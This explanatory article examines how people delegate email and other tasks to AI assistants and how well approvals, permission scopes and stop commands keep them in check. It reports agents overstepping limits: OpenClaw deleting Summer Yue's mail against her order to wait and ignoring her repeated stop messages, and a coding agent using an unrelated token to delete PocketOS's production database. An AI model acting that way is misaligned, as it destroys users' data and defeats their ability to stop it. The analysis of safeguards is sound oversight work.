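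*Blame My AI Agent*, published on November 25, 2026 by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, is the fullest account of giving AI assistants some of this control. For years he had emptied his inbox every day by snoozing messages, which hides them until later, and he was probably spending more time managing email than answering it. Muse, Duet and a dot now each send him a morning summary of his inbox. At first he didn't trust them and kept checking the inbox himself, but "a few months in" he had become comfortable with giving up control. When the article was published, Muse had been out for eleven weeks, dots for eight and Duet for five, so only Muse had been available for close to a few months.

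Siegler also had Muse build a page with a running checklist of emails he needs to answer, with any deadlines. Without specific instructions, Muse added the status of things he was waiting to hear about from others. He found Duet even better at this kind of work, and guessed that this might be because Anthropic's models are more advanced.

But he turns down every reply the assistants draft, because he wants to know what goes out in his name and what he is signing up for, and he finds reviewing drafts tedious. He doesn't think the drafts are bad. His refusal is a sensible response to approval fatigue, because someone who knows they won't read drafts carefully is safer rejecting them all than approving them all.

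Eric Hal Schwartz divided the work differently in TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went*, published on September 1, a week before Muse came out. He used ChatGPT Work's event-triggered tasks to let ChatGPT monitor all his incoming Gmail but interrupt him only when a message created a real obligation. It was then supposed to suggest a response and have a draft ready.

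| Decision | Siegler | Schwartz |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Gave it up, after a period of double-checking | Gave it up for the test |
| Drafting | Kept it | Gave up the first version |
| Sending | Kept it | Kept it |
| Committing | Kept it | Kept it, but with a suggested answer in front of him |

Casey Newton's dot answered a bookkeeper's questions and declined a radio show. Newton let it do some of his drafting and perhaps also send some messages and make some commitments for him, depending on what he approved beforehand.

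Sorting is an obvious first job to give an assistant, because people are getting more email. John Voorhees, the managing editor of MacStories, a site about Apple products and apps, wrote on October 2 in *How Agents Changed The Way I Manage Email* that a "tidal wave of AI-generated pitches" had hit his inbox that year. Publicists want his attention, and software can write pitches faster than any editor can read them. It can also write them to get past another assistant, for instance by adding a firm deadline. A pitch that demands an answer by Friday might then rank above a message from an accountant who set no deadline.

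At Muse's launch, Axios wondered whether mainstream consumers would give an assistant more and more access to their data. In *I tried Meta Muse for a week* (2026), Stephen Radochia said he had been slow to see the benefits of AI, but he recommended Muse as a first stop for beginners, partly because it puts the user at ease right away. Liking an assistant after a week takes much less trust than letting it decide which emails to show.

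These five people write about technology for a living, so their accounts can't show how many ordinary users do the same. Trying new products is part of their job, and they can write about the failures. They also risk less by letting an assistant filter their email, because missing a publicist's pitch usually does a journalist no harm, whereas missing an email from a child's school may cause a parent problems that same day. People who drop an assistant after a week are also less likely to publish an article about it. The accounts do show that a careful person can let an assistant decide what they read while refusing to let it write anything for them.

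### Mistakes that nobody sees

Sorting looks like the least risky of the four decisions because nothing leaves the account, but the safeguards in Muse and Duet don't detect emails that the assistant leaves out. Muse's Sentinel checks what goes out to the internet, and Duet's classifier looks for private details in outgoing messages. As with Gmail's AI Inbox, the user also gets no prompt to refuse the omission. Even read-only access, the safest choice Muse offers for email, lets the assistant sort, so it doesn't prevent these omissions.

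Suppose that a user gets 1,500 emails in a month, 100 of which need their attention, and that the assistant misses 3% of those 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Assistant mentions it | Assistant leaves it out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the user | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Doesn't need the user | 28 | 1,372 | 1,400 |
| Total | 125 | 1,375 | 1,500 |

The assistant has sorted almost 98% of the mail correctly. The user sees 28 harmless mistakes but not the three that matter. If one of the three senders writes again, the user learns about one miss and may reasonably conclude that the assistant misses about one important email a month. The other two emails might be an invitation that has now lapsed and a message from a client who has gone elsewhere. At three a month, the assistant would miss 36 important emails in a year.

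The user's corrections could make this worse. Users tell an assistant to stop when it flags a newsletter, but they don't complain when it leaves out something important because they never see the omission. An assistant that learns from complaints will therefore tend to mention less over time, and the inbox will seem calmer even though the assistant is missing more.

This also affects how far Siegler's growing trust counts as evidence that the assistants are reliable. While he was still checking the inbox himself, he could have caught an omission, so his confidence from that period is well founded. After he stopped, he mostly saw what the assistants selected. His best remaining protection is running three of them, since one may mention an email that another missed. But all three could easily miss the same message, such as a two-line note with a vague subject from an address he doesn't know.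 Running three also lets three companies' assistants read his mail. Most people won't pay for three, and Siegler is testing them to find the one he trusts most.

It is fairer, though, to compare the assistant with what people did before. Siegler admits that endless snoozing had become untenable. If the user in the example used to overlook five important emails a month, an assistant that misses three is an improvement, and it saves hours. The invented 3% could also be far too high for the best current models.

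Even so, people who miss an email while skimming their own inbox have usually at least seen the sender's name, and may remember it later. If an assistant never mentions the email, they have nothing to remember. Siegler jokes that anyone still waiting for his reply should blame his AI agent, an excuse that may work with a friend but that a tax office is unlikely to accept.

Spot checks don't help much. In the example, a user who read 80 of the left-out emails at random would have only about a one-in-six chance of finding any of the three misses. A record of the assistant's work helps only if it lists the emails the assistant read and left out. The list would have about 46 subject lines a day, which would take a minute or two to skim. This means quickly rechecking the inbox, but it is probably the best check available to somebody who wants to keep the assistant.

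An ordinary Gmail filter is less work than an AI assistant. It can star every message from the accountant, the school and the doctor, and the user can check the starred mail once a day. The filter won't catch an important email from a stranger, which is probably also the kind an assistant is most likely to misjudge.

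## OpenClaw and the inbox it began to delete

An email that Muse or Claude Duet leaves out of a morning brief is still in the mailbox. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, can do more lasting damage. In February 2026 it began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, who had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her answer. Yue is the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where her job is to get AI systems to do what people intend.

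### An assistant that people run themselves

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started OpenClaw as an experiment on his Mac in Vienna and published the first version in November 2025. Users install it on their own computer, often a Mac mini that they leave running, and send it instructions through a chat app such as Telegram. OpenClaw passes the instructions to a language model the user chooses and carries out the model's tool calls. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a typical job as watching a mailbox for suppliers' security warnings and messaging the user when one concerns a product they run. The first line of OpenClaw's website began with a more ambitious task, "Clears your inbox", as quoted in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026).

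OpenClaw's popularity surged in late January 2026. TechBriefly reported that OpenAI hired Steinberger on February 14 and promised to keep supporting OpenClaw as an open-source project, while several large technology companies barred their employees from using it. By August, it had been downloaded 4.7 million times in a single week, according to ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026). The number of users is probably much smaller, because one person may download several versions and some downloads come from automated systems.

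OpenAI and Google decide which of their assistants' actions need approval, and can tighten the rules for everyone at once. OpenClaw's developers only choose the starting settings, which each user then manages.

### What OpenClaw may do without asking

OpenClaw can run any command on the computer, read and write files, use network services and send messages through whatever channels the user connects, according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*. By default it runs commands on the user's machine without asking for approval, which the documentation calls "intentional UX", a deliberate choice about the user experience.

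OpenClaw's default approval rules seem to have loosened during 2026. Two days before Yue's post, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026) compared the approval system to a safety interlock. A command could run only if the settings and a list of permitted programs allowed it and, optionally, the user approved it. By April, *Exec approvals* described running without approval, which it nicknamed "YOLO" mode, as "now the default" unless the user tightened the settings.

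Permission to run commands is very broad. Google's scopes at least separate reading mail from changing it, but an agent that can run commands can list a folder, erase it or empty a mailbox under the same permission. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls such agents "insecure by default" because one loop combines text from strangers, add-ons, privileged access to the computer and the ability to act unsupervised.

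### What happened to Yue's inbox

Yue had used OpenClaw for weeks on a small test inbox she called her "toy inbox". It read the mail, suggested what to archive or delete, and waited for her decision. Then she told it to check her real inbox too and make suggestions, but "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

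OpenClaw started deleting emails from her inbox. Her screenshots, described by Willison (2026), show her asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed all its processes. Her February 23 post about it got nearly 10 million views.

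Sources differ on how much mail Yue lost. TechBriefly put it at more than 200 emails and Windows Central at hundreds, while the AI researcher Kate Crawford told a conference that the agent had deleted the "entire inbox". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. Yue gives no number in the posts these outlets quote. "Hundreds" is the safest estimate. She probably didn't lose her entire inbox, since she stopped the agent while it was still working through old mail. Neither Windows Central nor TechBriefly reported whether the emails went to the trash or were permanently deleted.

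Another OpenClaw user's mishap was certainly irreversible. The software engineer Chris Boyd gave the agent access to his iMessage account, and it sent more than 500 unsolicited messages to random contacts, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

### How compaction can lose an instruction

Yue blamed context compaction, the shortening of a long session's record so that the model can continue. A model can take in only so much text at a time, a limit called its context window. OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes what happens when a conversation gets close to the limit:

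1. The software has a model write a summary of the older messages.
2. It saves the summary and keeps the most recent messages word for word.
3. From then on, the model sees the summary in place of the older messages.

After compaction, the full conversation stays on the computer's disk, but the model no longer receives it. If the summary includes "the user wants old mail sorted for archiving or deletion" but omits "wait for approval", the model has no sign that anything is missing. Compaction is on by default, and users aren't notified of it unless they ask to be.

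A hypothetical example shows why the problem didn't appear in the test inbox. Suppose the model's window holds 200,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and each email takes up 500. A test inbox of 40 emails would use a tenth of the window, so compaction, the step that failed, would never run, even in weeks of successful use. A real inbox of 5,000 emails would fill the window about twelve times. If an instruction had a 95% chance of surviving each summary, it would have only about a 54% chance of surviving all twelve.

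Programmers had already run into the same problem with less at stake. In *Context Loss and How to Prevent It* (2025), a developer describes agreeing on a coding style with Claude early in a long session. After compaction, Claude recorded the style in the project's instruction file and then broke it in the last batch of files.

Yue's explanation is plausible but incomplete. If the agent lost the instruction to wait, that explains why nothing held it back, but not why it moved from suggesting deletions to making them. One person on X suspected that other instructions had told it to be proactive. Yue hadn't worked out the cause, and replied that she had removed all the instructions of that kind she could find but might have missed something.

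### Why her messages didn't stop it

Compaction doesn't explain the ignored messages either, because they were the newest in the conversation and OpenClaw keeps recent messages intact. The agent may have received them only after finishing a stretch of work, or the model may have received them in time and continued anyway.

Part of the problem may have been that OpenClaw's software didn't recognize some of Yue's messages as commands to stop. The software looks for certain stop phrases and ends the work when it finds one, whatever the model would have done. A day or two later, OpenClaw (2026) published a test release that added two of the messages Yue had sent, "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", to the list. If her agent was relying on the older list, another phrase might have stopped it.

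The software still recognizes a stop phrase only when it is the whole message. This presumably keeps "please stop sending me the weather" from ending an unrelated job, but "Stop don't do anything" may not count either. People shouldn't have to remember the right wording while their email is being deleted, so a stop button that works from the phone would be better.

### "Rookie mistake"

When an X user asked Yue whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails or had made a rookie mistake, she answered, "Rookie mistake tbh." She said she had become overconfident after the weeks with the test inbox. ForkLog reported that others asked what hope ordinary people had if an AI safety researcher had this trouble.

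Her verdict is partly fair, because she gave the agent the power to delete before she knew how it would behave with a large mailbox. But to foresee the danger, she would have had to know that compaction existed, that her real inbox would trigger it and that the summary might drop the one sentence she was relying on. OpenClaw didn't warn of this by default. Few people who want help with their email would think to check, so much of the blame lies with the design.

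### Instructions and enforced limits

The instruction "Don't action until I tell you to" worked only as long as it stayed in the model's context and the model followed it, even though it reads like an approval prompt. An enforced limit doesn't depend on the model. If Yue's account had been with Gmail and the agent had held only the gmail.readonly scope, Google would have refused every deletion, whatever the summary left out. The agent could still have suggested what to delete, which was all she wanted.

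| Limit on deleting | Where it sits | Does it survive compaction? | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait until I tell you" | In the conversation | Not reliably | The model loses or ignores it |
| A rule in a memory file | In text that the model can read again | Yes | The model ignores it |
| An approval prompt | In the software that carries out tool calls | Yes | The user approves without reading |
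| A read-only permission scope | With the mail provider | Yes | The agent finds another way into the account |

After the deletions, the agent replied that it had violated her instructions, and apologised. It also said it had written a hard rule into its memory to show a plan and get approval before acting. Moving the limit from the first row of the table to the second is an improvement, but the coding session shows that a model can break a rule it has just written down. The apology offers even less protection, because it doesn't restrict what the agent does next.

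Engineers can also make compaction less harmful. *Building an internal agent* describes an assistant that compacts its record at 80% of the context window and keeps the old text as a file it can search. This helps less with a forgotten prohibition, such as "don't delete", than with a forgotten invoice number, because a task that requires the number will prompt a search, while nothing will prompt a search for the prohibition.

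Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, argues that code should enforce the limits on an assistant. Lambert's own assistant can use read-only tools without approval. The software treats every other tool as one that makes changes, so it holds each request and shows it to Lambert, who has ten minutes to approve that exact action. Anthropic's coding assistant similarly follows permission rules that programmers set outside the conversation, as the company's *Configure permissions* explains.

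Lambert says this sort of control would have stopped Yue's agent, and it would have, as long as the agent had no way around it. Lambert's assistant has only the tools on Lambert's server, whereas OpenClaw can run any command. A single tool that runs commands can both read and delete, so the software would have to ask about every command, including harmless ones, and people soon stop reading prompts like that. Even Lambert's design, which groups up to six identical requests, would need at least 34 confirmations to delete 200 emails. A read-only scope needs no confirmations because it doesn't let the agent delete email.

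### The database deleted in April

A read-only scope limits one credential, and an agent may find others. In late April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database, which its customers depended on. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider, it deleted the database and the backups stored there.

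An account on bubbles.town gives the sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system for testing.
2. It found that a login credential didn't match.
3. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway.
4. It searched for a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the job.
5. Somebody had created that token for adding and removing web domains, but it could also delete production storage. Railway asked for no confirmation.
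6. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the backups in the same volume.

In *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, The Verge advised caution about the details because some came from the agent's own written explanation. A model's explanation of its actions is a plausible story composed afterwards, so the details about what the agent was trying to do are the least reliable. PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

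Yue deliberately gave her agent access to her inbox, which also let it delete emails. She had only given it an instruction, when she needed an enforced limit. Nobody gave the Cursor agent the job of managing Railway's storage, but it found a key. Crane's company, PocketOS, had something resembling a permission scope, but it let the key do far more than the company realised.

An emergency stop would also have been much less use to PocketOS than to Yue, who had at least three minutes in which a working stop command could have saved some of her mail. Nobody can read what an agent is doing, understand it and intervene in nine seconds, and a single call can't be stopped partway. Only a safeguard already in place could have helped, such as a token restricted to domains, a confirmation required by Railway, or a backup stored elsewhere.

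### Control intended and control granted

The six questions show how far Yue's agent went beyond what she had meant to allow.

| Question | What Yue intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| What can it read and change? | Read the inbox and suggest changes | It could delete mail and run commands on the Mac mini |
| Who starts the work? | Yue | Yue started the review, but the agent started the deletions |
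| Who approves each action? | Yue | Nobody |
| How long does it run unattended? | Until it had suggestions to show her | Until she killed its processes |
| Can its actions be undone? | There would be nothing to undo | Only if the mail was still in the trash or a backup |
| Can the user stop it? | Yes, with a message from her phone | Only at the computer |

The first row matters most, because with read-only access there would have been no changes to approve, undo or stop. People often grant more access than a job needs because they expect to want it later. Yue presumably meant to accept some of the suggestions and have the agent carry them out. She could still have done that by granting permission to delete after she had seen the list, though few people would bother to change an account's permissions halfway through tidying their email.

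### OpenClaw's safeguards in late 2026

OpenClaw's developers have done a lot of security work since February. In OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, Steinberger counted 1,309 security reports between January 10 and April 30. The project published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. The security firm Trail of Bits later confirmed 24 flaws, two of them serious and none critical, and the project fixed those it could act on, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). One lesson from the audit, relevant to Yue's case, is that when somebody withdraws an agent's access, the change should also apply to work already under way.

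Steinberger also disputed *Agents of Chaos*, a paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. He objected that they had disabled guardrails, given the agents administrator powers and used no sandbox, which isolates commands from the rest of the computer. The first two objections are reasonable, but the third is weaker because users have to turn on the sandbox themselves.

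Version 2.0, released at the end of August, blocks installations that would leave OpenClaw open to a network without a login. It also lets several people share a session, with controls over who may read or take part. According to Pogorelec, the developers say these controls are not a security boundary. OpenClaw's upgrade notes say that, since a September release, agents on the same installation can read one another's conversations, including those of other users, unless the user narrows the setting. The project advises people who don't trust each other to run separate installations.

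Most of this work protects the user from other people, but no attacker was involved in Yue's case. She was the one trusted person the design assumes, and the agent lost her instruction. For that kind of failure, OpenClaw has the longer list of stop phrases and an optional notice when compaction starts. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) also lets users correct GPT-6 Astra in the middle of a response on some connections. Users can turn on approval for commands or, with OpenAI's models, add a separate check on each action. By default, a new user's assistant still runs commands without asking.

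OpenAI, where Steinberger now works, is stricter with its own agents of this kind. It runs them in a sandbox, gives them their own identity, reviews their actions automatically and monitors them. A customer of the password company 1Password set up a simpler version at home, moving OpenClaw from a laptop to its own Mac mini with its own email address and password account, as if it were a new employee. This keeps the agent away from everything on the laptop, but it wouldn't have saved Yue's mail, because her agent was already on a Mac mini and she had connected it to her real inbox.

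## What usage records show about approval and supervision

Summer Yue's loss of her emails and the journalists' accounts of Muse and Duet are each one person's experience. The companies that run AI assistants have records of millions of sessions, including how often people approved an action, interrupted the work or let it run. Most of the published figures are about programming, because programmers started using these assistants first. Most also come from companies that sell the assistants, and outsiders can't check their records.

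### How often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some took place in Claude Code, where the researchers could follow each session from start to finish. The rest came through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. The researchers sampled 998,481 individual tool calls from the API but could not reliably link them into sessions. For privacy reasons, they had Claude classify the records instead of reading them themselves.

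A turn in Claude Code runs from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough for a typical user to keep watching. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Below the 99th percentile, turn length stayed about the same.

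Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so these users had chosen to turn that off. Anthropic interprets the increase as trust building steadily, but the experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The sample covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so reaching 750 sessions by mid-February took about five a day. People who use a tool that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start, and many of those who came to distrust it had probably stopped using it.

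Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that they had stopped approving each step and started watching the work, stepping in when something went wrong. That is plausible, but part of the increase may come from people who turned off the prompts and now have to interrupt actions they would previously have refused.

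In about 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct Claude in roughly 3% of turns. Whether that is enough depends on how many turns needed correcting.

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, accounting for 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 11% were to get approval before acting. Users get to make these decisions only if the model stops to ask, and Yue's agent deleted her mail despite explicit instructions to wait for her.

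A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), comes closer to measuring how much control people give up. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

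Claude took an average of about ten actions per user instruction, with about five for novices at the task and about twelve for experts. Since the people who understood the work best also let Claude do the most between instructions, carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason people give it this freedom. But the percentages weight all decisions equally, and one execution decision, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database, can matter more than the whole plan.

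### What a 93% approval rate can hide

Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company connects this with approval fatigue, but users who review each prompt carefully could accept just as many if most of Claude's requests are sensible.

Suppose two people each get 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are for dangerous actions.

| | Careful user | User clicking from habit |
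|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions refused | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Other actions refused | 60 of 990 | 69 of 990 |
| All refusals | 70 | 70 |
| Approval rate | 93% | 93% |

Two users have identical approval rates. The careful one reads every prompt and also turns down sixty harmless but wasteful actions. The other refuses when Claude has been slow or the task has changed, and happens to stop one dangerous action.

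Dangerous actions make up 1% of the prompts here, so catching all of them instead of none changes the approval rate by just one percentage point. The problem gets worse as models improve and dangerous actions become rarer. If only one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, the approval rate is almost useless for judging whether anybody would notice it.

Finding out whether people approve requests carefully or out of habit requires planting a request known to be dangerous and counting the refusals. Anthropic did this with paid testers, and their 13.6% refusal rate is much better evidence of habit than the 93% approval rate. Refusals also dropped late in a session, which fits fatigue, though the testers who got through fifty prompts may have clicked faster from the start. But Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single requests, so they evidently read some of what they approve.

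Since August 2026, an automatic check has replaced many of these approval prompts by default. This will make later figures on auto-approve harder to interpret, because users who worked without prompts in early 2026 had chosen to, while those who do so now may never have opened the settings.

### Single actions and whole jobs

In records of single tool calls outside Claude Code, about 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval requirement. About 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, but Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower.

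People were also less involved in harder tasks. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

The 0.8% is a share of tool calls, so the share of jobs that include an irreversible action could be much higher. Answering the accountant's email takes at least five calls, and only sending the reply is irreversible, but every job of this kind includes that call. Programming jobs can involve hundreds of calls that read and edit files, and software engineering accounted for nearly half the sample. If the average job took 50 calls and no job included more than one irreversible action, 0.8% of calls would mean that 40% of jobs included one.

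Claude also scored the calls for risk and autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Monitoring email and alerting people to urgent business messages scored 7.5 for autonomy, among the highest in the sample, and 1.7 for risk. Sending automatic meeting reminders scored about the same. The scores are rough, and Anthropic recommends using them only for comparison.

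Even so, the low risk score for watching email is probably misleading. The sample contains only tool calls, so it can't show when an assistant fails to mention an important email.

### What people delegate outside programming

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in assistant that can click, type and act in connected apps. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, studied its use between July and October 2025. They took 100,000 of the assistant's users, excluding business accounts, and classified every request in which it controlled the browser or acted in another app. Five of the six authors worked at Perplexity.

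Personal matters made up 55% of these requests and professional ones 30%. The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9.4%. Managing email made up 5.7%.

The requests were mostly to find things. People asked much less often for the step that would commit them to something.

| Subject of the request | Included a search | Included a committing step |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 49.1% | Sending: 9.6% |
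| Flights and other transport | 93.4% | Booking: 9.5% |
| Lodging | 92.9% | Booking: 5.5% |
| Restaurants | 73.8% | Booking: 25.0% |
| Job search | 57.1% | Completing an application: 65.7% |

Job applications are an exception. They are tedious, and a weak one usually does the applicant little harm, though "completing" a form may also have meant filling it in and leaving the user to submit it. Low stakes may also explain restaurant bookings, since a table is usually easier to cancel than a flight.

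About 31% of the email requests involved deleting messages or unsubscribing, three times as many as involved sending. People seem more willing to let an assistant delete mail than send it in their name. Most of the unwanted mail was probably advertising, but Yue's case also began as a clear-out.

Approval prompts probably can't explain why so few requests to Comet involved sending. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of such products, describes Comet as continuing on its own once started, whereas ChatGPT agent asked for approval before sensitive steps. If Comet's users kept the decision to send for themselves, they mostly did so by not asking Comet to send anything.

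They may also have had less deliberate reasons. The assistant was new, and some people may have tried a booking, watched it fail and gone back to doing it themselves. Others may have asked for a draft and then clicked "Send" without reading it, which would still count as drafting. The classification was also imperfect, matching a reference set 81% of the time at the level of single tasks. Sending email made up only 0.55% of all requests, so a modest number of wrong labels could change that figure noticeably.

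Newer evidence suggests that people outside programming now hand over longer jobs. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, June 2026) compared sessions on two Perplexity products that began with nearly identical requests. The company's agent, Computer, worked autonomously for 26 minutes per session, while its search product worked for 33 seconds. These figures cover whole sessions, so they can't be compared with Claude Code's 45-second turns.

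People who are new to agents may not know how to supervise one. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) tested OpenAI's Operator and a rival called Manus on 31 people who had never used an agent. Many were unsure how much detail to give the agent or what to do while it worked. It is hard to step in at the right moment, as experienced Claude Code users are meant to, without knowing that stepping in is part of the job.

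### What data people agree to share

Approving an action often means sharing data as well. Someone who lets an assistant book a flight also lets it give the airline their name, date of birth and card number. Wu, Yang and colleagues studied decisions about sharing data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026). They asked 205 people, recruited online, to train an imaginary personal assistant by telling it what it could share in invented situations, including some about health, finance and entertainment.

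The answers depended on the situation, the kind of data and how much the person cared about privacy, so it isn't useful to generalize about whether people trust assistants with their data. Someone may give a travel service their date of birth but refuse to let it read their phone's location.

Participants also often struggled to set the right limits, and allowed too much or too little. For example, someone booking a domestic flight might give the tool a passport number, which it usually doesn't need, or withhold the date of birth that the airline requires, which would make the booking fail. When the only setting is a switch that opens a whole mailbox, people can hardly avoid allowing too much.

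Wu and colleagues argue that assistants should learn to make these decisions for their users, because agents need so much information that asking about each piece would bring back approval fatigue. Each participant's answers were fairly consistent and resembled other participants' answers, so the researchers could build a model to predict them. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 66.9% for people whose earlier answers it didn't have.

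About 15 wrong answers in 100 would be tolerable if they were all refusals, because the assistant could then ask the user, who could say yes. A wrong approval could let the assistant share a medical detail, which nobody can take back. The model would also learn from what people clicked, which isn't always what they wanted. If someone approved everything out of habit, a model trained on their answers would accurately predict that they would approve everything. The study's participants were thinking about the question and had been warned that tools might be dishonest. Someone trying to book a flight before the price goes up may be less careful.

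### Do people hold assistants back?

Anthropic concluded in February that people give models less latitude than the models can handle, and called the difference a "deployment overhang". Part of its evidence was an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, by comparison, only 1 in 1,000 turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

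METR's figures have since risen a great deal. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Comparing 27 hours with the median turn of 45 seconds makes it look as if people use a tiny fraction of what the models can do.

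But METR's hours are the time a skilled person needs for the task, while Anthropic's minutes are the time the model spends working. If a programmer needs five hours for a job that Claude finishes in twenty minutes, METR would call it a five-hour task and Anthropic would record a twenty-minute turn. The first number is fifteen times the second, even though the user gave Claude the whole job. Anthropic itself says the two aren't directly comparable.

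A METR horizon is also the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Few people would leave an assistant alone with their email if it failed that often. Failures in METR's tests have no real-world consequences.

Even as a measure of ability, the 27-hour figure is imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time barely changed, but a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that size, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models also did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design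 new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further, arguing that such benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He compares estimates of how long a task AI can complete with 80% success. Those based on METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. If ordinary work is closer to the companies' figures, people who keep assistants on short jobs may be judging them about right. However, the estimates in his comparison are partly extrapolated from other benchmark scores, so the ratios aren't a direct measurement of the gap.

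A fairer test would compare METR's horizons with how long a person would need to do the jobs that users actually hand over. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to estimate how long an experienced person would need for requests to Codex, OpenAI's coding and work assistant. The share of sampled individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. For requests estimated to take an hour or more, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

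A quarter of these users had tried giving the assistant a full day's work, and much of any overhang among them may have disappeared within months of Anthropic's study. The estimates were based on what users requested, so they don't show whether the assistant completed the work. A user who made one big request in a month may also have made hundreds of small ones.

Fewer than 1% of the individual users active on ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous four weeks. Most people haven't started using a capable agent, so they aren't closely supervising one either. This could change quickly, because growth was fastest outside software development.

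Anthropic had another argument that doesn't depend on METR. The longest turns in its data grew smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that something besides ability was limiting them. This is reasonable evidence, but people take weeks to discover what a new model can do, and that delay would smooth out the jumps even if ability were the only limit. In programming in early 2026, models could probably have worked on their own for longer than they did. The size of that gap is unknown, and the ratio of 27 hours to 45 seconds doesn't measure it.

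The heaviest users run too much agent work to follow each step and interrupt, though they can still check results and answer questions. In June 2026, the top 1% of OpenAI's employees ran about 71 hours of Codex work or more in an average day, the equivalent of three agents working around the clock. The median employee ran 2.5 hours. Outside the company, roughly two-thirds of users never had two agents working at once during the week that Johnston and colleagues examined.

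### From code to email

Programmers can test whether their code works and restore the previous version if it doesn't, safeguards that people handling email lack. No test can establish whether a reply to an accountant was too curt, or whether a meeting was worth giving up an afternoon for. Anthropic cautions that its findings may not apply to work that is harder to check.

A two-line reply is easier to review than a hundred changed lines of code, so people may check outgoing messages better than the 13.6% suggests if there are only a few. Approval fatigue should also affect email replies, since it depends more on the number of prompts than on their subject. Someone who approves four replies a day will probably read them all, but someone who approves forty may well skip some.

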